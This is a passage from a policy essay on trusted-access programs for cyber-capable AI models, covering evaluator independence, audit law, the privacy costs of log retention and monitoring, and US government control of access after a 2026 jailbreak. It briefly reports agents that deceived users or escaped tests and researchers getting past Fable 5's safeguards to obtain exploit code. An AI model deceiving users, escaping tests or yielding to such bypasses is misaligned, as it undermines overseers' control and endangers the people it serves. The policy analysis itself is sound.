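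The developer still has considerable control over what evaluators publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact or block it, though Anthropic did neither. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

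METR published its approach to such assessments in October. Its terms with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. An audit of a bank's monitoring could use the same rule. The bank would remove confidential details, and the auditor would state whether its conclusions depended on them.

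The writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Wijk and colleagues partly support this criticism. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

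Even so, their report contains much that was embarrassing to OpenAI, and the public would know much less without it. The main problem is that developers decide whether to let investigators in. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deceived their users, escaped from tests or otherwise misbehaved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also sees value in outside assessments but leaves developers to decide when they are appropriate.

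A similar conflict of interest would affect audits of deployers. A bank that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and a developer may not want to fail a valuable customer. It would be better for the developer to keep a list of approved auditors and assign one at random. The bank would pay, and both companies would receive the full report.

### What existing rules require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its duties on developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that before releasing a frontier model, developers must publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks, though they may redact trade secrets and security details. The legal site Regulatory Oversight adds that developers have 15 days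 to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to life.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53. AI companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they claim. The report considers the law a crucial first step but says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. The advocacy group ARI is more critical. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

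California has started to address this with two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. TNW reports that the state must certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must also set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

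These laws may produce qualified auditors whom a developer could send to a bank. But SB 53 doesn't require the bank to monitor its staff's use of a model, so a check on whether it does would probably not count as a covered audit unless another state law required that monitoring.

Federal policy is even weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised independent audits, stronger internal controls and an independent board-level committee to review reports on those controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce these promises, and deployers face no new federal rules.

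The European Union's AI Act also focuses on the developers of general-purpose models. TNW reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the European Commission about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which lets the Commission begin an investigation. A third of the panel's members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Under the accompanying code of practice, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access to models, but the code doesn't define the term.

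Unlike the American measures, the AI Act requires some deployers to monitor their AI systems. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must monitor how the system operates and keep the logs under the company's control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who gets credit. The duty is mainly meant to protect the people affected by those decisions, and it usually wouldn't cover a security team that uses a frontier model to look for software flaws. Article 26 sets no detection rate or deadline for cutting off a user.

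None of these rules sets a standard for deciding whether a bank monitors a restricted model well enough. For now, the developer would have to write one into its contract. OpenAI's addendum for cyber customers already lets the company demand more documents and add conditions, so it could require customers to accept unannounced tests and meet a maximum response time. The developer could move a customer that fails to a lower tier until it passes, which would protect the public without giving every struggling customer a reason to hide its mistakes.

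## What monitoring costs in privacy

Monitoring a bank's use of a model, or testing that monitoring, requires collecting data about people. Identity documents show who the customer is. Prompts and responses show what the bank's staff asked and what answers they received. Records of behaviour, such as login times, request counts and past alerts, show how each person uses the model even if nobody keeps the prompts and responses.

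An employee who types a request at least knows about the model. A patient whose notes a doctor pastes into it may not, and never agreed to the developer's terms. Each kind of data can expose different things about the people and organisations involved:

| | Customer firm | Employees | Patients or clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Registration and ownership details | Passport and photo of whoever applies | Usually nothing |
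| Prompts and responses | Source code, plans, trade secrets | Mistakes, opinions, personal questions | Diagnoses, legal disputes, account details |
| Records of behaviour | When a project starts and how large it is | Working hours, output, past alerts | Little, unless a record names their case |

Zero data retention (ZDR) mainly concerns text, so records of behaviour are easy to overlook. OpenAI lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but the choice doesn't cover account data and usage statistics, which can include profiles of the customer's staff. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also applies to metadata and safety signals. A hospital might keep every diagnosis from the developer and still leave a record of which doctors used the model and when.

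### Identity documents and the companies that check them

A thief with a scan of someone's passport may be able to open accounts in that person's name. Losing face data is worse, because people can't change their faces the way they change passwords. Anthropic's process creates a template of the user's facial geometry from a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Persona does this work for Anthropic and has also checked identities for OpenAI.

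In February 2026, researchers looking into age checks at the chat platform Discord found that the age verification vendor Persona had left part of its software open to anyone on the internet. Gioino (2026) reported that the nearly 2,500 files they found showed Persona comparing faces with watchlists and screening names against lists of politically exposed people. According to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona told the security company that the files came from an isolated test environment and included no personal data, and that no customer used all 269 possible checks. Discord still dropped Persona after Discord users objected.

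A thorough know-your-customer (KYC) check needs some of the features that worried people. A developer can't screen applicants for sanctions without comparing their names with a list, but it can limit which checks Persona runs and how long anyone keeps the results.

ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that consumer privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access. The US Government Accountability Office has also warned about concentrating such data in a few vendors, since one break-in could then affect the users of many companies. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic is legally responsible for the data because it is the data controller, the party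 that decides why and how the data is used.

But Anthropic hasn't said what share of its users will face the check. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the company's privacy policy, which describes verification as something a user chooses to do. That choice is limited if users can lose their account for refusing. The advocates' objection is strong against checking everyone, but weaker against checking a few thousand security professionals who want a model that writes exploits.

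### Laws about who may read a prompt

Some customers, such as hospitals with medical records, can lawfully give confidential text to a model but have trouble letting the developer's staff read it. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally lets a hospital send patient data to an outside company that signs a contract to protect it. OpenAI offers such a contract, and a hospital that has signed it can use eligible services even when OpenAI retains the text. HIPAA therefore doesn't require zero data retention (ZDR).

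The difficulty comes when software flags a request. Suppose a poisons specialist asks what dose of a pesticide would explain a patient's symptoms. A filter could mistake the question for an attempt to plan a poisoning. If OpenAI had placed the hospital under Safety Retention, an OpenAI reviewer could then read the patient's notes. The contract may allow that, but the patient probably doesn't expect it.

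Legal privilege lets clients keep their conversations with a lawyer out of court, but they can lose it by sharing those conversations with outsiders. Lawyers can usually bring in outside help, such as a translator, without ending the privilege. A safety reviewer is a harder case because the reviewer serves the developer's purposes, not the client's. A lawyer defending an accused hacker may need to ask a model how the seized malware works. Cyber safeguards are designed to flag such requests, so a reviewer could end up reading confidential details of the defence.

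In Switzerland, bank employees and contractors who reveal a client's data can go to prison. US banks must keep their reports on suspicious transactions secret. If an analyst uses a model to draft one, anyone who reads the log can learn that the report exists, and the bank has to be sure that storing the draft with the developer doesn't count as disclosing it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all of these customers if they handle Europeans' data. Its purpose limitation rule bars a company that collects personal data for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one. A clinic writes notes to treat a patient, so a developer's scanning them for signs of weapons work could be an incompatible use. Anthropic partly answers this objection by promising to use the retained data only for safety.

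Minimisation, the duty to keep no more personal data than necessary, is harder to satisfy. Anthropic says it needs data for "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security points out, doesn't argue that the period has to be 30 days. GDPR has no general ban on security logs, so Willing overstates the problem in reporting that regulated firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data breaks GDPR requirements. But a company has to justify the logs it keeps, and Anthropic would have a much stronger case if it published how much misuse it catches with 7, 14 and 30 days of data.

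### Microsoft's refusal

These worries had already led Microsoft to limit its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new retention rule, according to a report by The Verge that Reuters relayed on June 10, 2026, the day after the model's release. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, an investigation might expose customer data or corporate details to a rival.

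Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to customers through Microsoft Foundry and GitHub Copilot, while its own staff could still use other Claude models under ZDR, according to Free Press Journal. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, told Copilot users that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models, required data retention. Those customers could weigh the risk to their own data, but Microsoft also had to consider data that other companies had entrusted to it, so its position was less inconsistent than it looks.

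Buyers had reason to be surprised. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explains that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out.

Microsoft is an unusual customer because it competes with Anthropic and has other strong models to use. It lost less by refusing than a small software firm would. But few companies are better equipped to monitor their own staff, and a rule based on developer visibility deterred a customer that would probably have done very well on a test of self-monitoring.

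### How stored logs acquire other uses

A court can open logs to many more people than the Anthropic reviewers Microsoft worried about. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other publishers joined it. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But on May 13, she ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

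According to OpenAI's chief operating officer in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or ZDR customers, for whom OpenAI had no text to save.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to store what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If someone in Chicago deleted a chat in June 2025, a copy could therefore still be in OpenAI's legal archive months later. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could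 open it.

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. They asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then offered only the conversations that a search had linked to the publishers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders for all 20 million on January 5, 2026. In his view, the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs adequately protected users' privacy. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded.

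That reasoning fits someone who typed their own question, but not a patient whose doctor typed it for them. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a rare illness, a job and a small town may together be enough to identify someone.

OpenAI (2025) told the court that Wang had also ordered it to give the same 20 million logs to a second group of plaintiffs. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce 88 million more, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described these conversations as anonymous and recently discovered, and said the two sides had not yet discussed how to protect privacy when handing them over.

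OpenAI's defence of its users also serves its own interests, since the logs could help the publishers win. In July, the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people uninvolved in the case. By early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the main questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

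The 20 million conversations came from ChatGPT, where people want their chat history kept, so monitoring didn't create most of the problem. But the preservation order also covered ordinary API traffic, which OpenAI logs by default to look for abuse. A promise to delete logs after 30 days is only a company policy, and a judge can suspend it. That risk is a better argument for zero data retention (ZDR) than the fear of reviewers snooping, because the developer's internal rules can't prevent a court order.

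Police can also obtain stored conversations, usually with a warrant in the United States. Developers sometimes contact the police without being asked. Anthropic did so during the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI has made its criteria for referrals more flexible since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A log that a developer keeps mainly to catch hackers can therefore become evidence of a threat of violence or a crime unrelated to AI.

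Forrester raised a broader suspicion about government access, noting that Anthropic's 30 days matched a period in a White House framework for sharing frontier models with the government. It said that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now adjacent concepts. The match is weak evidence, because that framework covers models before release, not customers' conversations.

### When the employer holds the logs

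Customer-held logs solve several of these problems. The patient's notes stay with the hospital, which already has them. The lawyer's colleagues review the lawyer's alerts, and Microsoft wouldn't have to show its secrets to a competitor. But a court can still order the customer to produce the logs, which might not have existed under traditional ZDR. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises organisations to treat conversations with AI as records that a court may demand.

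Employees may be worse off when their employer, rather than the model's developer, monitors their conversations. A reviewer at Anthropic can read a flagged conversation but has little reason to care who wrote it, while a bank monitoring its own staff knows the writer's name, manager and salary. People ask models things they would never ask their boss, such as how to handle an illness at work or whether their unpaid overtime is legal. An employee who used the model to draft a complaint about fraud at the bank would leave the draft in an archive that the bank controls.

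Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic looks only for signs of serious misuse, but the archive also holds ordinary conversations. The bank sets the rules on who may open it, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't limit what else the bank may do with it. Anthropic says businesses have long monitored their staff for insider risk and now want help monitoring agents. The same records could be used to monitor both staff and agents.

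Employers could already log what their staff typed, but EFS gives them a safety reason to do it. A bank that preferred not to keep conversations may now have to store them itself to get the strongest model without sharing them with Anthropic.

False alarms make monitoring more intrusive. Suppose the monitoring at a bank with 10,000 employees wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each month. If these errors fall at random, about 11% of staff (1 − 0.99¹²), or more than 1,100 people, will have at least one false alarm within a year, and a colleague may have read their conversations as a result. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would be about 120 people.

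The law protects some employees better than others. The GDPR covers staff as well as customers, and in Germany a works council elected by employees has a say before their employer introduces technology that can monitor them. Private employers in the United States have much more freedom. A bank in any country could keep managers out of the archive and forbid its use in performance reviews without reducing detection, because the software would still scan everything.

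### What privacy protections cost in detection

Other protections make misuse harder to find. If a developer kept logs for seven days instead of 30, it would hold about 77% less text at any moment, and a court order to stop deleting would preserve fewer past conversations. But if an attacker asked three related questions on days 1, 6 and 10, the log on day 10 would contain only the last two. The software might still recognise the plan, but it would have less evidence.

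Keeping conversations for a shorter period hampers detection of a busy attacker much less, because criminals who use a stolen key for three weeks probably leave suspicious traffic in each of those weeks. A developer could also delete the text after a week and keep only a brief risk label for longer. It would then know that something had looked odd but couldn't reread the conversation to find out why, and the labels would still be a record of someone's behaviour.

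Anthropic doesn't say how long a period EFS examines. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to space out their requests, but it also means customers can't judge whether the period is longer than necessary.

A developer could protect more people's privacy by storing only the conversations that its filters flagged. It would then keep very few patients' notes, but it would miss attacks whose parts all look harmless, and catching those is the main reason for cross-session monitoring. A hospital can get some of the same privacy benefit by using an older Claude model with zero data retention (ZDR) for patient letters and a newer one, with retention, for its software. The developer loses little ability to detect misuse, because the older model is less dangerous, but the doctors don't get the best model for their letters.

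The least burdensome safeguard is to log human access and limit it to a few reviewers, as Anthropic does. Eligible customers can also get their own access logs. These measures should discourage reviewers from looking at records out of curiosity, but they don't protect the archive from a court order or a hacker. The main drawback is that a small team may be slow to reach an urgent alert. When the customer holds the logs, an outside auditor or staff representative should be able to inspect the access record, because otherwise the customer would be checking only itself.

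OpenAI's Private Retention goes further by excluding almost all human review. Patients and clients gain a lot from this, but OpenAI loses human reviewers who might recognise that an alarming request came from a poisons specialist.

A bank can tell all its staff in advance that it monitors their use of the model, what it looks for and who reads the alerts. This has few drawbacks, and it may deter some would-be thieves. Telling an employee about an open investigation is riskier, because a guilty one could delete evidence or move to another account. The bank could instead tell the employee what it read after it closes the case.

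If an employee appeals, the bank has to explain at least roughly what caused the alert, and a dishonest employee could learn from the explanation. That risk is small once the bank has cut off the employee's access. If the bank has 100 false alarms a month and half of the employees flagged appeal, hour-long reviews would take 50 hours a month, or about a third of one analyst's time.

Patients and clients have no account with the developer and usually can't appeal to it. Anthropic promises breach notices under its agreements with customers, so even those go to the organisation first. A hospital therefore has to protect its patients before it sends anything. It can remove names and dates of birth from the notes, which hardly affects detection, because a dangerous question about a virus is just as easy to recognise without the patient's name.

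## Who is left out and who decides

A small hospital that removes names from its notes still has to pay for the rest of its monitoring, including people to answer alerts, a lawyer to read the developer's terms and storage for the logs. A large bank already has all of these, so a rule that treats every applicant the same can shut out the small ones. In 2026 the US government also began to influence who got access, for reasons that had little to do with how well customers monitored their staff.

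### Why a monitoring rule favours size

Most of the cost of monitoring doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If keeping an analyst on duty at all times costs $750,000 a year, a bank with 10,000 users pays $75 per user, while a hospital with 200 users pays $3,750. Legal review is similar, because a contract takes as long to read for 200 users as for 10,000. Log storage does grow with use, but it costs little.

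Larger deployers also have more influence. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) after months of talks with large US financial institutions. It might not have noticed if a hospital with 200 users had turned down Fable 5 because of its data retention rule.

Four typical applicants might compare like this:

| | Large bank | Small hospital | Independent security researcher | Open-source maintainer |
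|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff to answer alerts | Day and night | A few IT staff in office hours | Only the researcher | A few volunteers, or none |
| Legal review | In-house lawyers | Outside lawyer | Usually none | None, unless a foundation helps |
| Log storage | Existing cloud account | Often through a supplier | Personal account | Personal or foundation account |
| Contact with the developer | Account manager and industry groups | Often through a supplier | Application form | Application form or grant program |
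| Who relies on them | Account holders and other banks | Patients | Users of the products they test | Everyone who runs the software |

A self-monitoring rule makes little sense for the researcher. She can install logging software, but she would be reviewing her own alerts, and if she misused the model, only the developer could stop her. She may also accept data retention by the developer more readily than a bank would, because she usually holds less of other people's confidential data. A developer could therefore let individuals qualify by agreeing to retention, and require a staffed alert queue only from organisations that keep their own logs.

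OpenAI's tiers don't offer her that choice, because only businesses can get Red access. She could register a company and apply again, but she would still have no colleagues to check her work.

### Who depends on whom

The bank and the hospital both run open-source software that volunteers maintain. Suppose the bank uses a restricted model to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. It can patch its own copy that afternoon. The hospital stays exposed until the maintainer checks the report and releases a fix, and the hospital's supplier passes it on. If the maintainer can't use the model, checking and fixing the flaw will probably take longer, which gives attackers more time to find it too.

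Refusing the hospital access probably does less damage. A hospital seldom has the source code for its scanners or records system, so it couldn't fix most of the flaws a model found. It mainly needs suppliers who have access and enough IT staff to install their updates. A developer that can vet only a limited number of applicants should probably put maintainers and medical software companies ahead of hospitals, even though the hospitals' patients are the people at risk.

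Open-source maintainers can get some of the benefit of a frontier model without full access to it. By April 2026, OpenAI's free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. A maintainer who only receives scan results has few ways to misuse the model, so OpenAI has little reason to ask how well the project monitors itself. OpenAI's Codex Security also checks its findings and proposes fixes, which should save volunteers some work.

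### The people missing from the figures

Developers' figures show roughly how many customers they admit, but little about who those customers are. Project Glasswing's June expansion covered a little over 15 countries, so most countries probably had no member. The totals Anthropic and OpenAI have given for their programs don't include the number of applicants they refused or a breakdown by sector and size.

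Without figures on applications and refusals, outsiders can't tell whether a program turns away one small applicant in 20 or 19 in 20. Complaints from rejected applicants would be an unreliable guide, because a security consultant may keep a refusal quiet in case clients take it as a bad sign, and people who expect to fail may never apply. Developers could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals by applicants' country, sector and size while revealing almost nothing to attackers. They could group the smallest categories to protect applicants' privacy.

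Identity and location rules can exclude people no matter how well they could monitor their use of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for physical government ID, which a refugee may have lost and which someone with only a digital identity card can't provide. Anthropic also bans use from unsupported countries, though a programmer there may maintain code that American banks run every day. Developers have good reasons for these rules, since they can't easily keep out someone they can't identify, and sanctions law forbids some sales.

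### Objective criteria and discretion

An automated identity check helps people who don't know anyone at the AI company. A researcher in Nairobi with a valid passport should get the same answer as one in San Francisco. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to automate more of its access decisions over time.

The upper tiers leave much more to OpenAI's judgement, and its terms let it suspend a customer for the sake of its own business as well as for safety. That could worry a security company that competes with one of OpenAI's chosen partners.

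OpenAI needs some of this discretion. Attacks can move too fast for it to hold a hearing before suspending an account. But turning down an application is never that urgent, so OpenAI has time to give the applicant a reason. It also needs to keep some warning signs secret, because attackers would learn to avoid them. This justifies not explaining how it spots a fake account, but it is a poor reason not to tell a hospital how many security staff the hospital needs.

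### How Washington became a gatekeeper

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, says the order set up a voluntary process in which the government could test a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other "trusted partners". Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners. This effectively gave the government a role in deciding who got early access, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the public might never see the benchmarks that determine which models qualify, because the government would classify them.

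The order also said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

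Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the alarm arose because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

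Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but at least one outside expert agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that he found no risks that other public models didn't also present (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

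Officials' concern was serious enough to make a short pause to investigate defensible. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could turn into weapons, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model with safeguards added. Fable had been public for only three days, and nobody could be sure that a trick that worked on minor flaws wouldn't soon work on major ones. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The secrecy and the choice of nationality as the test are harder to defend. Officials may have chosen nationality because export controls, which depend on who is foreign, were the quickest legal tool available.

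The order covered people the government had good reason to trust. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, yet the order barred British nationals from the model.

Customers had to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. A bank's personnel department can probably do that, but an open-source project may not know its contributors' legal names, let alone their citizenship.

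### How access came back

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so Fable's users still bear part of the burden.

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable, the safer version, stayed off for everyone until July 1. This order makes sense if officials cared more about knowing the users than about the model's safeguards, which is also the reasoning behind trusted-access programs. But Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on June 30, so officials seem to have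 trusted American organisations first.

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. Two White House offices had asked for the limited release, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving customers one at a time, according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI didn't name the customers, and its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House made its decisions.

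In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. OpenAI went along with the request because it thought this was the quickest way to a wider release. The model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, it had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but hadn't built a complete working attack on its own.

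The general release came on July 9, after more testing by the Commerce Department's CAISI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the text of the June order, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight and had good reason to doubt that the request was optional. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary "in name only". The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

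In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was taking over the choice of partners for future releases. The article linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws. The claim that future partner lists would need explicit approval came from one unnamed person, but a White House official said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

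### The framework nobody can read

On August 1, the administration finished the framework that the June order called for, and three days later showed it to selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes some of the contents of Washington's private AI rulebook, based on accounts from people familiar with it. The rulebook reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The government has therefore adopted a kind of monitoring requirement, but it applies to people who handle a model before release,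 not to the customers who use it afterwards.

Open-weight models are exempt from White House vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Their developers avoid a review, but some told Nolan that the exemption might hurt them because customers could prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. The exemption also covers models that attackers can run with no monitoring at all.

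It is even less clear who counts as a trusted partner. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although companies were confused about the program. A hospital that wanted to join would not know whether it needed more analysts, different software or political support.

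Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House that month to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest developers, because smaller and open-source companies had mostly not seen the rules. The government has a fair reason to classify its tests of hacking ability, since they could reveal which weaknesses it fears most. But it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a hospital applies for early access.

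Other countries have less influence still. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use these models is moving out of open politics and into national security. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls, not have them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). A foreign bank that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

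### What applies in December

By December 2026, the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol had ended. As far as the public record shows, no US order now bars foreign customers in general from the newer versions. Developers decide most cases under their own rules on identity, location and use.

The June order and the August framework still appear to govern the voluntary review of new models before release. The framework had not been published as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies still didn't know how to engage with the government, who would review their models or which models were covered. It is therefore unclear whether officials must approve the partners who get early access to a model.

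The release of GPT-6 Astra in September looked more like OpenAI's usual practice. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak program got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It is unclear whether the government helped decide who got access first. Commerce could try another order like the one in June, because Congress has not settled whether the department has that power.

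### Nationality, official approval and monitoring

Nationality is sometimes relevant to risk. A hostile government may be able to force its citizens to share what they learn, and US police can more easily arrest someone in the United States. But the June order treated an analyst at a Canadian bank the same way as a Chinese spy. It also wouldn't have stopped a foreign hacker using a key stolen from an American customer, because the account would still have looked American.

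Monitoring made no apparent difference to the order. Anthropic had introduced its 30-day retention rule for Fable partly to find and shut down successful jailbreaks, as it said in its response. A foreign bank lost access whether or not it had analysts on duty all night.

Official approval has a better justification, because the government knows things that developers don't. OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules lists classified intelligence among the resources that no private company can replicate. An intelligence agency might know that a respectable applicant is a front for a foreign state. Neither a registration number nor a well-staffed alert queue would reveal that, and a front could also keep excellent logs.

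The government can warn a developer about a suspicious applicant without deciding who else gets access. If officials control the whole access list, they can use it to do favours. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. It gives no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if the list and the reasons for it were secret.

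Monitoring capacity is fairer than nationality as a criterion for access in one important way, because applicants can improve it and testers can check it. Unlike a Canadian rejected for their nationality, a hospital that fails a timed drill can hire help and try again. That advantage depends on small organisations being able to afford the help.

### Reasons, appeals and published rules

The simplest remedy is to publish the rules for getting access. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that investors and executives want this too. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". The start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that developers could game published benchmarks. An applicant could also game a published monitoring standard by buying software and ignoring its alerts, but unannounced tests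 would catch some of that.

Governments could also publish the conditions under which they will restrict a model. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one possible standard, which rates the severity of jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it gives people abilities they can't get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things, and probably low on the second. A government using this scale would have had little reason to ban Fable. But the companies drafting it make or sell the models, so someone independent should assign the scores.

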